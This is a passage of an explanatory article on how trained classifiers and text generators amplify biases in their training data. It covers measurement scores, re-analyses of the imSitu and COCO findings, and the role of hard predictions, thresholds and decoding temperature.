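# Bias amplification by trained models and the role of confounding in training data

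## What it means for a model to amplify a bias

A machine-learning model amplifies a bias when its output shows a stronger association between a label and a personal attribute than its training data does. In the best-known case, *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a model trained on photographs in which about two thirds of the people cooking were women. In new photographs, 84% of the people the model identified as cooking were labeled as women. "Bias" in this literature usually means only the association itself, whether or not it is unjust.

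### Classifiers, labels and attributes

A classifier is a program that uses the observable features of a case to predict something else about it, called the label. For example, the features might be the pixels in a photograph of a person, and the label might be whether that person is cooking. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels well in a training set, which here consists of many photographs that people have already labelled. Developers then run the classifier on a test set of labelled photographs not used in training, since it can do well on examples it has memorised and badly on new ones. Both sets normally come from the same source, so the share of women among the cooking photographs is about the same in each.

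Every photograph also has an attribute, a property that should not drive the prediction. Here the attribute is whether the person is a woman or a man. Most of the image studies record gender in two categories, as annotators perceived it, and several note that this is crude.

The textbook chapter *Classification* describes how many classifiers reach an answer in two steps. The model first computes a score for each case, ideally the probability of the label given the features, and then applies a threshold to turn the score into an answer. A threshold of one half gives the fewest errors when the scores are accurate. With that threshold, if a photograph has a 70% predicted probability of showing cooking, the answer is "cooking". This answer is called a hard prediction, and it doesn't include the 30% predicted probability that the photograph shows something else.

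### Reproducing, amplifying and reducing a bias

A hypothetical test set has 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. In it, 60 of the women and 30 of the men are cooking, and the training set has the same proportions. The table gives invented counts for three models.

| | Women with the label "cooking" (of 100) | Men with the label "cooking" (of 100) | Gap between the two rates | Women's share of "cooking" images |
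|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 67% |
| A model that reproduces the bias | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 67% |
| A model that amplifies it | 75 | 15 | 60 points | 83% |
| A model that reduces it | 50 | 40 | 10 points | 56% |

All three models correctly label a total of 90 photographs "cooking", but they divide those 90 differently between women and men. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English language learners, defines amplification as the disparity between groups in the model's predictions minus the disparity in the data. This gives a score of 0 for the model that reproduces the bias, +30 points for the one that amplifies it and −20 points for the one that reduces it.

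Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a score of zero means only that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels in the dataset. The model in the second row still gives women the label "cooking" twice as often as men. It may also be wrong about many individuals, because the 60 women it labels as cooking need not be the 60 who are. A perfectly accurate model always scores zero, since its predictions match the labels.

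### Why amplification is puzzling

One would expect a model fitted to data to match the data's statistics, and there is a precise reason for expecting it. Write *X* for the features of a photograph and *Y* for its label, with *Y* = 1 for cooking. The score with the smallest average squared error is the true frequency of the label among cases with the same features:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

This score is calibrated, which means that events with a predicted probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. It is also calibrated within any group that the features identify, so 70% of the photographs of women with a score of 0.7 show cooking. The scores of all the women therefore add up to the number of women cooking. If 80 of the 100 women score 0.7 and the other 20 score 0.2, the sum is 56 + 4 = 60, as in the data.

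Ordinary models can come close to this ideal. *Classification* describes a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained to predict income from census records in California, Texas and Florida. Without any adjustment for fairness, its scores on new records were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women. *Introduction*, another chapter of the same textbook, concludes more generally that by default models should "faithfully reflect disparities found in the input data".

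In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) ask why models that learn to fit their training data should amplify its biases instead of just reproducing them. Hall and colleagues ask the same about classifiers. The calibration argument does allow for amplification, because it applies to an ideal score, which a real model only approximates from a finite number of examples. It also concerns probabilities, whereas the usual measures of amplification count hard predictions.

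### Amplified relative to what?

A claim of amplification needs a baseline, and discussions of bias often switch between using the training data, the real world and equality between groups as the baseline. In the table, the model that labels 50 women and 40 men as cooking reduces the bias of its training data but still falls ten points short of equality. The real world may differ from both the training data and equality. If women did 55% of all cooking, every row of the table, including the one for the training data, would overstate their share.

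Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between a dataset and the world as it is. Their example is arrest records used as data on crime, which make groups that the police arrest more readily look more criminal than they are. Societal bias is a gap between the world as it is and the world as it ought to be, so even accurate data can reflect it. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that how the world ought to be is a moral question, which a description of the world cannot settle. Equality between groups is one possible standard, but it needs a supporting argument.

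The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, took the output of FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, and scored how strongly a person's occupation swayed the model's choice of pronoun. They left the output alone and changed only the baseline:

- Against an even split between "he" and "she", the score was about +0.14.
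- Against counts from English Wikipedia, one of the sources on which the underlying model trained, it was about +0.04, with a margin of error of 0.03.
- Against United States labour statistics for 2016, it was about −0.13.

So the same sentences count as amplifying a bias, amplifying it slightly or reducing it, depending on the comparison. Wang and Russakovsky add that it would be simplistic to conclude from the last figure that the model has no problem. The model favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the bias for some occupations and weakened it for others, and much of this variation is lost in an average.

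Unless qualified, amplification means that a model's bias is greater than the bias in its training data. The amount measured can depend on which training examples are used for comparison. Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written prompts. Women made up about 25% of the people in training images with "engineer" in the caption, but 10% of the engineers the model generated. The researchers measured bias as the distance from an even split, which gives 25 points for the training data, 40 for the model, and an amplification of 15. But many of the captions mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. Among training images whose captions didn't mention gender, only about 10% of the engineers were women, so the model did not amplify the bias relative to those images.

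### Amplification and unequal error rates

A model can also treat groups differently by making more mistakes about one than the other. In the running example, a false positive is a photograph labeled "cooking" in which nobody is cooking, and a false negative is a photograph of someone cooking that doesn't get the label. Comparing these error rates between women and men is a common test of fairness, but it is different from measuring amplification.

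Wang and Russakovsky use a constructed dataset to show how bias amplification differs from a difference in accuracy. In the dataset, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. Suppose a classifier labels every man correctly. If it labels 35 women as painting, including all 30 who are, its accuracy on women is 87.5%. If it instead misses five of the 30 and labels only 25 women as painting, its accuracy on women is still 87.5%, and the difference in accuracy between women and men is unchanged. But the first set of labels strengthens the link between women and painting, and the second weakens it. Comparing false positives between women and men would detect only the over-prediction, while comparing true positives (the painters the model correctly labels) would detect only the under-prediction.

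The two ideas are connected by simple arithmetic. Within a group, the number of positive predictions exceeds the number of true cases by the false positives minus the false negatives. Write FP and FN for these two counts and *n* for the size of the group, with subscripts for women and men. Where the data link the label to women, the growth in the gap is

amplification = (FP_w − FN_w) / n_w − (FP_m − FN_m) / n_m

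For the amplifying model in the table, this comes to 15/100 − (−15/100), or 30 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* applies this kind of decomposition to test scores. Amplification arises there when the model gives too many undeserved high scores to students who are not English learners and too few deserved ones to students who are.

Under this formula, errors can also be unequal without any amplification. If a model makes 20 false positives and 20 false negatives among the women, and five of each among the men, both terms are zero, although the model is far less reliable for women. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions showed almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but false positive rates differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared.

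### Confounding and proxies

A label and an attribute are confounded when they vary together in the data, so a model can use one in place of direct evidence for the other. Statisticians use stricter, causal definitions of confounding. If most of the people cooking in the training photographs are women, signs that a person is a woman help predict cooking, even though they don't show that she is cooking. A third feature, such as a kitchen in the background, may be correlated with both the label and the attribute.

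A proxy is a feature that carries information about an attribute without naming it. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ties and dresses, which still indicate gender when every face is blurred. Weak proxies also add up, so a whole browsing history can be good evidence of a person's gender even though a visit to one website is poor evidence. Deleting the attribute from a dataset therefore does not prevent a model from using it.

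### Why the data are not the whole explanation

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset "surprisingly sticky". Abeba Birhane, writing in the online encyclopedia OECS, likewise objects to the slogan "bias in, bias out", which blames only the data. The slogan fits a model that reproduces a bias but not one that amplifies it. In the table, the data account for 30 points of the gap, and the other 30 come from the model or from the way people use it. The data still matter, because there must be an existing bias to amplify. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when they trained models on images in which group and label had no association.

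Developers can therefore try to reduce bias by changing the model's design, training or settings, as well as by collecting better data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained image generators fixed and varied only the sampling procedure, the series of steps that turns random noise into a picture. Some settings reduced the bias and others amplified it.

The added bias can also spread to the people who rely on a model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants worked with a moderately biased system and mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly, resisting only when the bias was extreme. According to the same article, studies typically find larger effects in the output of language models than in their training data or in the people who wrote it. The case of the engineers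 is a reason to test this sweeping claim by checking whether the output and the data in each study were comparable.

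## First evidence and measures based on counts

Zhao and colleagues presented the cooking result at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, and won its award for the best long paper of 2017. They measured amplification by counting how often a label and a gender occur together. Many later studies adopted or adapted their score, and some of those studies found faults in it. Correcting one setting in the original experiment removes nearly all the amplification measured in one of its two datasets.

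### Two datasets and a joint prediction

imSitu is a collection of about 125,000 photographs, each with a small table describing a situation. The table names an activity, such as cooking, and the nouns that fill its roles, such as a woman as the agent (the person who acts). Zhao and colleagues dropped activities not centred on people, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images.

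COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes, with a list of the objects in each. It doesn't record gender, but every image has five captions, so the researchers searched those for the words "man" and "woman" and discarded images whose captions mentioned both. They also discarded object types that rarely appeared with people. This left 25,000 images and 66 object types.

Men outnumber women in both imSitu and COCO. In the training data, 64.6% of the verbs in imSitu and 86.6% of the objects in COCO appeared more often with men. For 47% of the verbs, one gender made up at least 70% of the agents, and for 38% of the objects, men made up at least 70% of the people.

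For both tasks the researchers used a conditional random field, a model that predicts several linked answers together. A neural network first turned each photograph into numerical features. The model then scored every possible combination of answers and selected the one with the highest score. In COCO, the score was the sum of one part for the gender and one part for each pairing of that gender with an object. A person's apparent gender could therefore change whether a hard-to-see object was labeled, and an object could change the predicted gender when the person's gender was unclear.

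### The original score

Write c(y, a) for the number of images with the label *y* and the attribute value *a*. The bias score is the share of a label's images that have this attribute value:

b(y, a) = c(y, a) / Σ_a′ c(y, a′)

For the label "cooking", women's share is the number of images of women cooking divided by the number of images of anyone cooking. With two genders, a label counts as biased toward women if their share is above one half. With *K* groups, the cut-off is 1/*K*.

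The researchers computed this share twice, once from the human labels in the training set (b*) and once from the model's predictions on new images (b̃). They then averaged the change over all *N* labels:

mean amplification = (1/N) Σ_a Σ_y [ b̃(y, a) − b*(y, a) ], counting only pairs with b*(y, a) > 1/K

With two genders, each label enters the sum once, under the gender that has the majority. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = +0.17. The score is convenient because people don't have to label the new images, as long as they come from the same source as the training images.

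On the development set, the average amplification was 0.050 for imSitu, so the majority gender's share rose by five percentage points. For COCO, it was 0.036 in the article's text but 0.032 in its results table. On a separate test set, the averages were 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO.

The results behind these averages varied widely. Bias grew for 66% of the objects but only 46% of the verbs. It grew more where the training data were more skewed. Among labels with a training bias above 0.7, the mean increase was 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects. For the verb "serving", men's share fell from 40% in the training images to 12% in the predictions. For "tuning", it rose from 88% to 100%.

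### Only positive correlations count

Wang and Russakovsky raised three objections to this score. One is that it leaves out every group whose share of a label is below the cut-off. They constructed an example with three groups, here called A, B and C:

| Group | People with the label | People without it | People to whom the model gives the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 40 (the right ones) |
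| B | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Group A has 40 of the 70 positive labels, or 57%, which is above the cut-off of one third. B has 14% and C has 29%, so neither counts toward the score. The model also assigns 70 positive labels, 40 of them to A, so A's share doesn't change and the score is zero. Intuitively, though, the bias has grown, because the model assigns the label to no one in B, the group least likely to have it, and to everyone in C, two thirds of whom already had it.

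With only two groups, A and B, the problem is milder, but the score is still inconsistent. A model that labels A correctly and gives the label to nobody in B raises A's share from 40/50 to 40/40, which scores 0.20. A model that labels B correctly and gives the label to everyone in A raises the share from 40/50 to 50/60, which scores 0.033. Each model makes ten mistakes, all in the direction of the existing bias, but the first model's score is six times the second's.

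### When one group is larger

A more serious problem is that the score can get the direction of the bias wrong. Suppose a dataset has 90 men, of whom 30 are cooking, and 30 women, of whom 20 are cooking. A woman is twice as likely as a man to be cooking (67% against 33%). But men make up 30 of the 50 people cooking, because the dataset has three times as many men as women. Their share of 0.6 is above one half, so the score classifies cooking as biased toward men.

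A model that labels every woman and no man as cooking exaggerates the association between women and cooking as far as possible. Men's share of the predicted cooks falls from 0.6 to 0, and the score is −0.6, which would normally indicate a large reduction in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky found the same mistake in COCO, using the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men were 56% of the people in images with an oven, so ovens counted as biased toward men under the original score. But a man and an oven occurred together in 1.03% of the images, less than the 1.29% expected if the two were unrelated, so ovens were associated with women. The model strengthened this association by lowering the men's share by ten percentage points in its predictions, but the original score for this change was −0.10.

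### Two directions in one number

The original score compares predicted labels with predicted genders, so it can't show which of the two predictions is wrong. If a model predicts too many men with keyboards, it may be predicting keyboards that aren't there when the person is a man, or it may be classifying women as men when there is a keyboard in the picture. These errors have different consequences and remedies.

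Keyboards were one of the examples that Zhao and colleagues had singled out. Men's share of the keyboard images was 0.70 in the training data and 0.83 in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two possible causes by holding one side at its true value:

- Among images of men, the model predicted a keyboard in 0.20%, although 0.32% had one. It was finding too few keyboards with men.
- Among images with a keyboard, the model predicted a man in 78%, although 70% showed one. It was finding too many men.

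The amplification thus came from the gender predictor, so changing how the model recognises keyboards would not have helped. Keyboards also may not have belonged on the list. Men appeared in 70% of keyboard images and were about 71% of the people in the whole dataset, so a keyboard image was no more likely than any other to show a man.

### The directional score

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a replacement, directional bias amplification, that deals with all three objections. For *K* groups and *N* labels, it is

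score = (1 / KN) Σ_a Σ_y s(a, y) · Δ(a, y)

The term *s* gives the direction of the existing bias:

s(a, y) = +1 if P(a, y) > P(a) · P(y), and −1 otherwise

P(a, y) is the fraction of images with both the attribute value and the label. The product P(a) · P(y) is the fraction expected if the two were unrelated, so a group no longer counts as correlated with every label just because it is large. Pairs that occur together less often than expected enter the sum with a minus sign instead of being left out. If such a pair is even rarer in the model's predictions, the change is also negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the score rises.

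The term Δ is the change from the data to the predictions, and it has two versions. A hat marks a predicted value:

- Attribute-to-label: Δ = P(ŷ | a) − P(y | a). This is the change in how often people of group *a* get the label. It shows whether the attribute sways the predicted label.
- Label-to-attribute: Δ = P(â | y) − P(a | y). This is the change in how often the model assigns people with the label to group *a*. It shows whether the label sways the predicted attribute.

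In the example of the 90 men and 30 women, cooking is positively correlated with women and negatively with men. The model raises the women's rate from 2/3 to 1, a change of +1/3. It lowers the men's rate from 1/3 to 0, a change of −1/3, which becomes +1/3 because *s* is negative. The average is 0.333, whereas the original score was −0.6. The label-to-attribute score is zero because the model identifies everyone's gender correctly.

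The example with three groups works the same way. A contributes 0, B contributes +0.2 and C contributes +0.333, for an average of 0.178 instead of 0. The two models that each made ten mistakes now get the same score, 0.1.

*BRIDGE the Gap* measures how much the gap between groups' rates grows. With two groups and one label, the attribute-to-label score is half that growth.

The new score needs more information than the old one because Δ requires true labels for the test images, in addition to the direction *s* from the training set. The sizes of its two versions also can't be compared directly. Only about 0.3% of the men in COCO appeared with a keyboard, so even a large relative change in that rate is small in absolute terms, whereas the men's share of the keyboard images can change by tens of percentage points. Wang and Russakovsky advise comparing scores only within one direction and one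 dataset.

### Hiding the people

To check that bias amplification can differ between the two directions, Wang and Russakovsky trained a neural network to predict gender and the same 66 objects in COCO. They used the original images, images with the people covered by noise, and images with the people covered by a solid mask. Hiding a person removes most of the direct evidence of gender, so gender should have less influence on the predicted objects, and the objects should have more influence on the predicted gender. Each figure below is an average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

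| Score | Original images | Noise over the people | People fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count-based score | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| Attribute-to-label | 0.001 ± 0.002 | −0.004 ± 0.001 | −0.005 ± 0.002 |
| Label-to-attribute | 0.027 ± 0.013 | 0.043 ± 0.009 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |

When the people are hidden, the directional scores show more bias in the model's guesses about gender but less influence of gender on the predicted objects. The original score roughly doubles, which could lead someone to conclude that the whole model had become more biased. An application that needs only the objects would have no reason to predict gender, and without those predictions there would be no label-to-attribute amplification.

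The averages move as expected, but the evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table. The intervals for noise and full masking overlap in every row. The attribute-to-label score also starts at about zero, so there was no amplification on average for masking to remove. Masking instead made the model weaken the association slightly.

The effect on the gender guesses is clearer for individual objects. For keyboards, label-to-attribute amplification was 2 percentage points with the people visible, 17 with noise over them and 31 with a full mask. For laptops it rose from 5 to 17. Cups did not follow this pattern, with a score of about −12 points in the original images and −14 with full masking.

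*DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) repeated the experiment with 12 objects and two other trained networks. The data included somewhat unequal numbers of men and women for each object. In one network, a vision transformer, the label-to-attribute score rose at every stage of masking, from −0.023 to 0.060. The original score stayed within 0.002 of zero until the last stage, when it rose to 0.015. At that stage, a box covered the whole area around the person.

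### How much of the 2017 finding survives

Wang and Russakovsky also found that the model had predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images in the released COCO predictions, although only 71.2% showed one. They changed only the threshold at which the model predicts "man", using a separate set of images to choose a value that gave the right overall share of men. Measured amplification on the test set fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021.

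A general tendency to answer "man" could produce most of the original figure of 0.040, even if the model had learned nothing about particular objects. The score treated about 57 of the 66 objects as biased toward men. If a model adds 4.4 percentage points to the men's share for every object, the score rises for those 57 and falls for the other nine, and the average change is 0.032.

This explanation doesn't work for imSitu, where the model raised the women's share for cooking and serving but the men's share for tuning. A general excess of one gender can't cause both. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), whose team included two of the original researchers, found the same pattern for most activities using a similar model on imSitu in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*.

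They also tested whether the amplification came from forcing the model to give a single answer. For each activity, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to men and to women, rather than counting each image once under the model's top answer. If the model gave a 60% probability that an image showed a man cooking, that image added 0.6 to the count for men. Amplification was 0.097 with top answers and 0.032 with probabilities. The men's share differed from its training value by more than five points for 173 activities with top answers and for 109 with probabilities. About a third of the amplification was therefore already present in the probabilities, before they were reduced to a single answer.

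Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, measured bias amplification on both datasets again with a newer network. (The first author is Dora Zhao; Jieyu Zhao led the 2017 study.) Tokas and colleagues measured it on imSitu with nine networks. The table shows the results on the original score, with the figures from these two studies converted to the same scale.

| Dataset | Study | What differed | Original score |
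|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | Zhao and colleagues | 212 verbs | 0.050 (development), 0.042 (test) |
| imSitu | Jia and colleagues | Similar model | 0.097 (top answers), 0.032 (probabilities) |
| imSitu | *Men Also Do Laundry* | 361 verbs, plus indoors or outdoors | 0.025 |
| imSitu | Tokas and colleagues | 205 activities, none skewed beyond 3 to 1 | −0.001 to 0.002 for eight networks, 0.256 for one |
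| COCO | Zhao and colleagues | 66 objects | 0.040 (test) |
| COCO | Wang and Russakovsky | Same predictions, new gender threshold | 0.001 |
| COCO | Wang and Russakovsky | New network, threshold matched to the data | 0.010 |
| COCO | *Men Also Do Laundry* | New network, 52 objects | −0.006 |

Little remains of the average effect for COCO, since the original score is close to zero or slightly negative in every later measurement on unaltered images. The directional scores do show amplification, but almost only when the models predict people's gender from the scene. *Men Also Do Laundry* reports a label-to-attribute score of 0.022 and an attribute-to-label score of about zero, close to the 0.027 and 0.001 that Wang and Russakovsky obtained with a different network.

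For imSitu, the finding holds up better, but its size depends heavily on the model and the choice of verbs. The near-zero results from Tokas and colleagues are weak evidence against the finding, because their analysis left out every activity with at least three times as many images of one gender as of the other. Going by the 2017 study, those activities should show the most amplification. The directional results are harder to reconcile with the finding. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, both directional scores for imSitu are within 0.003 of zero, although the original score is 0.025. The scores measure different things, since the original compares two predictions with each other and each directional score compares a prediction with the truth. Nobody has shown which kinds of error account for the gap between the scores on imSitu.

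An average close to zero can also be misleading because large changes in opposite directions cancel. In the unmasked COCO images, Wang and Russakovsky measured label-to-attribute amplification of +27 points for baseball gloves and −13 for trucks, although the average was under 3. *Men Also Do Laundry* gives a more extreme case from an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, in which changes of +0.61 and −0.60 for two labels produced a score of about zero. Its remedy is to average the absolute values of the changes. Tokas and colleagues point out that the resulting score can't distinguish a model that amplifies bias from one that reduces it. Random differences between the training and test images also raise the score.

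The other reason is that ordinary mistakes weaken associations. If a model guessed everyone's gender at random, its guesses would have no connection with any label, and the count-based scores would be negative. An inaccurate model can therefore exaggerate an association in some cases and weaken it in others, and the score reflects only the net effect. In Tokas and colleagues' analysis of the COMPAS records of US defendants, a decision tree that predicted each person's race was right only 69% of the time, and its label-to-attribute score was −0.078. When the researchers added random errors to the true data until it was as inaccurate as the tree's predictions, and measured bias by how well one variable predicts the other, the result was +0.063.

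### Why balanced data score zero

Both count-based scores depend on the direction of the bias in the training data, so they fail on a balanced dataset, which has no such direction.

Tokas and colleagues drew a balanced sample from COMPAS, with 874 people in each of four groups: white and black defendants who had or had not been arrested again within two years. A decision tree trained on their ages and criminal histories predicted a new arrest for 603 of the 1,748 white defendants (34.5%) and 800 of the 1,748 black defendants (45.8%). The predicted rates differed by 11 points, although the actual rates were equal. Yet the directional score was exactly zero in both directions.

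The zero follows from the formula. In balanced data P(a, y) equals P(a) · P(y) for every pair, so no pair passes the test for a positive correlation and *s* is always −1. For white defendants, the tree lowered the rate of predicted arrests by 15.5 points and raised the rate of predicted non-arrests by the same amount. For black defendants, the changes were −4.2 and +4.2 points. Because *s* is the same for all four changes, they add up to zero, as they would for any predictions. The original score is also zero, because every group's share is exactly one half, so no share exceeds the cut-off and the sum has no terms.

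A tiny imbalance in the data can determine the sign of the score. If the data had contained one more black defendant with a new arrest, *s* would have been positive for that pair, and the directional score for the same predictions would have been about +0.06. With one more white defendant instead, it would have been about −0.06. Tokas and colleagues simulated many combinations of biased data and biased predictions and found that the score was zero whenever the data were balanced, however biased the predictions were.

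A model can amplify bias even when equal counts make the measure zero, because equal counts only rule out an association between the attribute and the recorded labels. The images may still contain unlabelled objects that appear more often with one gender, and a model can learn from those. Detecting this amplification takes a measure that doesn't need an initial direction of bias, such as how accurately a second model can guess people's gender from the first model's predictions.

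## Why choosing the likeliest answer exaggerates a correlation

A model can amplify a bias even if it has learned its training data perfectly. A hard prediction keeps only the most likely label, which is usually the most common one in the person's group when a photograph gives little evidence. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an extreme case in which two thirds of the female healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time. A classifier that labelled a random two thirds as nurses would preserve the ratio but be right only 56% of the time.

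### A perfect classifier that amplifies

Most photographs contain some evidence of the label. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 80% of people in group A and 20% in group B have label 1, while the rest have label 0. The classifier receives each person's group and one measurement, *x*. In both groups, *x* is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +*m* for people with label 1 and −*m* for people with label 0. The larger *m* is, the better *x* separates the labels.

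For a member of group A, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of label 1:

log odds = 2mx + log 4

The term 2m*x* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities at *x*. Log 4 comes from group A, where label 1 is four times as common as label 0. For group B, this term is −log 4. The most accurate classifier predicts label 1 whenever the log odds are positive, which in group A means whenever *x* is above −t, where t = log 4 / (2m). It therefore still predicts label 1 in group A when *x* is between −t and 0, even though such values are mild evidence against label 1.

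Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *z*. In group A, the classifier predicts label 1 for a fraction Φ(m + t) of the people who have it and Φ(t − m) of those who don't, so

P(prediction = 1 | A) = 0.8 Φ(m + t) + 0.2 Φ(t − m)

For m = 1, *t* is 0.693 and the result is 0.8 × 0.955 + 0.2 × 0.379 = 0.84. Group B mirrors group A.

| Evidence | Group A with label 1 | Group B with label 1 | Gap | Accuracy |
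|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | 80% | 20% | 60 points | |
| Predictions, m = 2 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 98% |
| Predictions, m = 1 | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 89% |
| Predictions, m = 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 88 points | 81% |
| Predictions, no evidence | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 80% |

There is almost no amplification when the evidence is strong, but the errors become lopsided when it is weak. At m = 0.5, out of every 100 people in group A, about 16 get label 1 when they shouldn't, and only about 2 don't get it when they should. A classifier that ignored the group would weaken the association instead, giving label 1 to only 61% of group A, and its accuracy would fall from 81% to 69%.

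In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues proved a general version of this formula. Their version gives how much the best classifier over-predicts the more common label in a whole dataset, and the example applies it within one group. The excess depends only on how common the label is and how well the evidence separates the two labels, and it is zero when both labels are equally common. They call this kind of amplification unavoidable because removing it makes the predictions less accurate.

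They also tested four public datasets, using a simple classifier that assumes normally distributed evidence. In data on drug consumption, where the more common label made up 78% of cases, the classifier over-predicted that label by 12 percentage points, while the formula gives about 16. In diabetes records, the excess was 8 points, while the formula gives 9. In the other two datasets, the excess was 2 points where the formula gives 3, and 4 points where it gives 1. The agreement is approximate because real data don't fit the assumptions exactly.

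Hard predictions exaggerate the majority label within each group, but this doesn't always widen the gap between groups. If 90% of one group and 60% of another had label 1, and there were no evidence beyond group membership, the most accurate classifier would give everyone label 1, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to zero. In the worked example, the gap grows because the two groups have different majority labels.

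### Why the probabilities keep the true rate

The classifier's probabilities contain none of this excess. Write *s* for the score, the predicted probability of label 1, and suppose that it is calibrated within each group *a*, so that P(Y = 1 | s, a) = s. Then

average of s in group a = average of P(Y = 1 | s, a) in group a

= P(Y = 1 | a)

The scores in group A therefore average 0.8 whatever the value of *m*, so all the amplification in the table comes from the threshold. With no evidence, everyone in group A scores 0.8 and gets label 1. Likewise, in the earlier example of 100 women whose scores added up to 60, a threshold of one half would label 80 of them as cooking.

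The proof requires calibration within each group, because a model can be calibrated over the whole dataset while its scores are too high for one group and too low for the other. The new cases must also follow the same distribution as the training data. If only half of group A had label 1 in the new data, a model without evidence would still give everyone in the group a score of 0.8. At m = 1, the classifier would predict label 1 for 67% of the group.

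### When the probabilities are biased too

The model studied by Jia and colleagues was not well calibrated and amplified bias in its probabilities as well as in its top answers. To separate the two effects, they changed the probabilities as little as possible while bringing the men's share for each activity close to its value in the training data. This lowered the average amplification in the probabilities from 0.032 to −0.005 and left only 5 activities where the men's share differed from the training data by more than five percentage points.

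Correcting the probabilities reduced amplification in the top answers only from 0.097 to 0.067. About two thirds of it remained, as one would expect if choosing a single answer adds bias of its own. Accuracy barely changed, going from 23.2% to 23.1%.

As the model began to overfit, meaning that it fitted peculiarities of the training images, its probabilities moved closer to 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues suspected that this was a main cause of the bias in the probabilities but did not test it.

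Overfitting can also have the opposite effect, as Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found in *Distributional Generalization*. They labelled small photographs "animal" or "object" and deliberately labelled 30% of the cats "object". Since 70% of cats were still labelled "animal", the best classifier would call every cat an animal. But a neural network trained until it made no errors on the training set called roughly 30% of new cats objects, so its hard predictions reproduced the split in the data instead of exaggerating it.

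A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. If 30% of the training cats have the label "object", it will give that label to about 30% of new cats. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of this result for nearest neighbours and found similar behaviour in neural networks and decision trees. The worked example therefore describes a classifier close to the most accurate one. A model that memorises uncertain cases can avoid this amplification, but it makes more mistakes.

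### Temperature and other decoding rules

Programs that generate text can also either keep a range of answers or take the most likely one. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule selects one.

Sampling at temperature 1 draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At any other temperature *T*, the program first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "she" has a probability of two thirds and "he" one third, the odds are 2 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 4 to 1.

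| Decoding rule | "She" | "He" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 59% | 41% |
| Temperature 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 94% | 6% |
| Always the likeliest token | 100% | 0% |

Taori and Hashimoto proved that sampling approximately preserves bias even when the model is imperfect. If the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most δ, the association in the sampled labels differs from the association in the data by at most δ. This guarantee does not cover choosing the top answer. They trained a model on imSitu to select the top-scoring combination of activity and gender. Across activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the agents, the average share of women was about 70% in the data and 90% in the predictions.

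Other common rules also favour likely answers. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total is 90%, it leaves a 67/33 split unchanged but turns a 95/5 split into 100/0. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and looks for the most probable complete one.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling in German-to-English translation. Where the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of decoding because the beam-search model had less training. The researchers stopped training it after a third of one pass through the data so that both systems would have the same overall quality score.

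The results with fully trained models are better evidence. Lower temperatures and beam search shifted the pronouns toward whichever gender was more common in the training text. These were male pronouns in English and "sie" in German, which can mean "she", "they" or "you". The reversal suggests that decoding favours the more common word, regardless of its gender.

### Chat models at temperature 1

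Sampling at temperature 1 preserves the split in the model's probabilities, but that split may already differ from the one in the data. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this later training makes the likeliest answers even likelier, because human raters favour typical text even when other answers are equally good.

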